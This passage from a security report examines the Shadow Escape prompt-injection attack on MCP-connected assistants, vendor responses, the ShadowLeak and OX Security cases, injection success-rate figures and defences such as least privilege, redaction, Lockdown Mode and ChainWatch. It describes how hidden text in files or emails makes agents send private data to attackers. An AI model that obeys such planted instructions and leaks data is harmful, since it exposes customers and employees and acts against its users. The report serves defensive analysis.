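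The *McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook* itself is much more cautious about agents. Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) call agentic AI one of the fastest-growing trends they studied, but say that interest and investment were still low compared with more established technologies.

McKinsey asked about agents in a later survey, and the figures were far below 80%. In *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), published in November, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of an AI agent system in at least one function, and another 39% had begun experimenting. By mid-2026, the share expanding their use had risen to 40% among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue but was still 22% among smaller ones, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). These figures are closer to the evidence Operant needed, but they cover all kinds of agents and don't show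 how many connect to company data through MCP.

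## Vendor responses and the defences available

According to the release that CIOL printed, Operant had reported Shadow Escape to OpenAI and started applying for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, by the time it announced the attack. More than a year later, web searches turn up no CVE number for the attack and no statement about it from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Either may still exist, and a company may have replied privately.

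In its release, Operant mentions reporting Shadow Escape only to OpenAI, which is a little odd. Operant blamed the protocol and also named Claude and Gemini as affected. OpenAI could change ChatGPT but couldn't change MCP by itself. Anthropic still ran MCP in October 2025 and donated it to a Linux Foundation body that December, as Tom's Hardware reports.

### Which flaws get a CVE number from OpenAI

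OpenAI can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. Under a policy dated 20 November 2025, the month after Operant's disclosure, it generally assigns them to flaws in software it distributes, such as a desktop app, and generally doesn't assign them to flaws in what runs on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). It doesn't assign numbers to misconfigurations, and the policy excludes jailbreaks and other "AI model safety vulnerabilities".

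OpenAI could reject a report like Operant's on any of these grounds. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers. If the attack needed a database account with very broad access, OpenAI could treat that as the customer's misconfiguration. It could also classify a model following hidden instructions as a safety problem, although the policy doesn't mention prompt injection. We don't know whether OpenAI applied any of these rules to Shadow Escape.

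The lack of a CVE number is therefore weak evidence against the attack. Adversa AI listed ten zero-click attacks on AI agents and counted CVEs for only three. Vendors either patched the other seven without an advisory or declined to act. Practice differs between companies, since EchoLeak received a CVE number even though it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an online service.

### ShadowLeak and the OX Security dispute

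OpenAI's response to ShadowLeak is much better documented. The security company Radware found this attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can search the web or a user's mailbox and write a report. The attacker sent an email with instructions in white text. When the user asked for a summary of the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, found the employee's name and address, and sent both to the attacker's server by opening a web address there.

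Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI said by early August it had fixed the problem, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. OpenAI marked the case resolved on 3 September and confirmed to The Record that the report came through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Radware said it had not seen anyone use the attack in practice.

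OpenAI could fix the flaw without solving prompt injection in general, because Radware had shown a specific route through one product and OpenAI ran both the agent and the servers it worked from. The general problem remained. In December 2025, OpenAI patched ZombieAgent, another Radware attack that used ChatGPT's memory and connectors, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

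Anthropic responded very differently to a 2026 report from OX Security, another security company. The flaw in that report lets an attacker run commands on a computer, whereas Shadow Escape misuses tools that work as intended. A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that Anthropic's official development kits will run whatever command they find there. If an application lets a stranger's input reach the configuration, the stranger can take over the machine.

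Anthropic called this behaviour "expected", declined to change the protocol and said developers were responsible for cleaning the input. It also told OX the flaw wasn't a valid vulnerability because it required explicit user permission, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX disputes this for at least one product, the programming tool Windsurf, saying the attack needed no user interaction. Anthropic updated its security guidance to advise caution with certain MCP adapters, but OX said this left the underlying problem in place, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers*. The CVE numbers OX lists all belong to products built on MCP, not to the protocol itself.

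### Who is responsible

Operant's Bhavsar blamed the protocol for Shadow Escape, while Anthropic, in its reply to OX, left safety to the developers who build on the protocol.

The MCP specification partly supports Bhavsar, because it says only that a person "SHOULD" be able to deny tool calls. *Trivial Trojans* (2025), a paper on data theft through MCP servers, points out that a badly built client could therefore run every call silently. Changing "SHOULD" to "MUST" would give customers a clearer standard to hold developers to. The change alone wouldn't ensure compliance, though, because an MCP server can't check what the host shows on the employee's screen.

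Several parties could each have prevented the theft at the insurer. The model's developer influences how often the model obeys hidden text. The host's developer decides whether to ask the user before data leaves, and the server's author decides whether a tool returns one record or the whole table. Only the insurer chose to connect its customer database and a web-request tool to the same assistant. Although it didn't create the weakness, it can remove either connection without waiting for anyone else.

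### Screening documents and training models

The earliest place to stop the attack is the upload, where a host can strip out invisible characters and flag text that a human reader couldn't see. This takes little effort and would catch the crudest versions of Shadow Escape, but it would miss an instruction in ordinary black type on page 60 of a manual, where few employees would read it.

Software that judges meaning can go further, but it makes mistakes. MCP-Guard, a research system, checks MCP traffic with fixed rules, then a trained classifier, then a language model. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports that it reached 89.63% accuracy. If a document filter had the same error rate on harmless files, it would wrongly block about 100 a week at an insurer that uploaded 1,000.

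Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks, so that the company could use it to find and fix weaknesses before release (OpenAI, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish the share of injection attempts that succeed against their models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August results, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports the October results. For Anthropic's models, VentureBeat covers the February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) covers the June tests of Claude Fable 5.

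| Model, 2026 | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Programming, attacks that adapt to the model, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
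| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection, OpenAI's tests | 2.87% |

The companies use different tests, so the table can't be used to rank their models. Results can also vary widely by setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment but failed to resist most in another. Neither environment closely resembles an assistant that reads PDFs and queries a database. OpenAI's category for indirect attacks is the nearest to Shadow Escape because it includes instructions in uploaded files. Direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, succeeded against GPT-6 Sol only 0.01% of the time.

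A rate of 2.87% may sound safe, but an attacker can plant many documents. If each had that chance of success, independently of the others, the number needed for an even chance of at least one success would be:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - 0.0287)} \approx 24$$

The true number is probably higher, because attempts aren't independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 would have risen above 78.6% by the eighth try, but attackers needed far more attempts to reach that level. Evidently, nearly every attack fails in some scenarios. Even so, repeated attempts more than quadrupled the attackers' success rate. As TechRepublic notes, OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

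A company's summary can also hide mixed results. Anthropic reported in its system card that Claude Mythos 5, a model released alongside Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, despite the reassuring headline. Both findings can be true because the card covers several tests. OpenAI has since released newer models, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers.

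### Limiting what the assistant can reach and send

The insurer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and limit the damage when it does. Least privilege, which database permissions have supported for decades, does this at the discovery stage. For example, the MCP server can log in as the employee and return only one customer's records at a time.

But individually reasonable permissions can combine to create the lethal trifecta. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of more than 177,000 MCP tools, which found that the share able to change something outside the assistant rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Many of these tools could be used to send data out. The insurer could use one assistant to read outside documents and another to access customer records, without giving either one the other's access.

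Approval prompts work best when they are rare. A host could let an employee look up a single customer without a prompt, but require approval before every call that sends data outside the organisation, with the prompt showing the data and its destination.

Blocking outbound channels doesn't depend on the employee's attention or the model's judgement. If the web-request tool accepts only a short list of addresses, the hidden passage can't make it contact the attacker's server. The list has to exclude places where outsiders can read what the assistant writes. In the Atlassian attack, the data left through a support ticket, which any address list would have allowed.

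ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies this idea. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise and some other plans (Privacy Guides, *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, 2026), and made it more widely available in June. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites. It also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. OpenAI says most users don't need it.

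Lockdown Mode would not automatically stop Shadow Escape. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps and MCP connections stay on, and Lockdown Mode doesn't disable them all. If an insurer left its web-request tool enabled, an attacker could still use it to send data out. OpenAI advises against enabling any action in an untrusted app, and against enabling write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), Check Point also found a flaw that let data bypass Lockdown Mode's restrictions, and OpenAI fixed it in September.

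Redaction removes sensitive values instead of blocking the route they would leave by. It protects more if it happens before the model reads the records. If the MCP server replaces Social Security numbers with asterisks, the model can't send them. Filtering outgoing data is less reliable because an attacker can have the data encoded first, as *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, points out. Redaction also prevents the assistant from helping with tasks that need the hidden values.

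### Detecting suspicious sequences of calls

In Shadow Escape, a customer lookup and a web request may each look normal, so a filter that checks one call at a time can pass both. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes software that sits between the MCP client and its servers and checks the whole sequence of calls.

ChainWatch would turn each call into 20 numbers. They record, among other things, whether the call reads data or uses the network, how sensitive its inputs are, and whether it carries data from an earlier call. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen states from visible events, would then assign the call to one of six attack stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration. For calls $v_1$ to $v_T$ and stages $s_1$ to $s_T$, such a model computes:

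$$P(s_{1:T}, v_{1:T}) = \pi(s_1)\,B(v_1 \mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} A(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,B(v_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of starting in a given stage, $A$ is the probability of moving from one stage to the next, and $B$ is the probability of seeing a call with those features at that stage. Five rules would then check the stages of the latest ten calls. The rule most relevant to Shadow Escape blocks a network call that carries data from a sensitive read made up to five calls earlier.

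Narayan and colleagues have designed ChainWatch but haven't built it or estimated the probabilities in $A$, because they found no suitable set of labelled attack sessions. They have only traced five attacks through the rules on paper, using feature values they assigned for illustration. In one, planted text in a public GitHub issue makes a programming assistant read private files and publish them, and the rule would block the fourth call. These examples show how the rules should work but don't measure detection or false-alarm rates.

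ChainWatch would also lack one of its main signals in a Shadow Escape attack. The employee uploads the guide straight to the host, so the hidden passage never crosses the connection that ChainWatch monitors. ChainWatch would have to detect the attack from the later read and transfer. An honest employee who looks up a claim and has the assistant email the customer produces much the same pattern, so the insurer would need to specify which destinations are normal.

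### Operant's recommendations

Operant's five recommendations, which CIOL lists, cover several of these defences. Most of the work doesn't require a special security product.

| Recommendation | Effect on Shadow Escape | Special product needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all assistants with MCP access | Reveals which ones combine private data with an outbound channel | No |
| Apply least privilege to MCP tools | Reduces the records within reach | No |
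| Allow only listed servers and block untrusted connections | Can block the transfer | Usually not: host settings and a firewall may be enough |
| Monitor sensitive data and redact it automatically | Removes valuable data before it leaves | Not for fixed fields, which the MCP server can mask; yes for scanning free text |
| Install guardrails that detect and block theft as it happens | May stop the transfer | Yes |

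Shadow Escape uses servers the company has already approved, so a list of approved servers would not stop it by itself. The list must also cover the addresses those servers can contact. Operant's recommendations don't include asking employees to approve outgoing calls, although some hosts already offer that check at no extra cost.

Acharya and Gupta argue for combining defences. They compared 12 published defences and found that none covered more than 34% of the 23 attack methods they list. Their own combined design covers 91%, but only in theory. Many of the 23 methods, such as impersonating a server, are not used in Shadow Escape, so a defence that scores low on their list could still stop it. For example, a strict limit on outgoing addresses does nothing about most of the methods, but it would block the web-request route that Shadow Escape uses.
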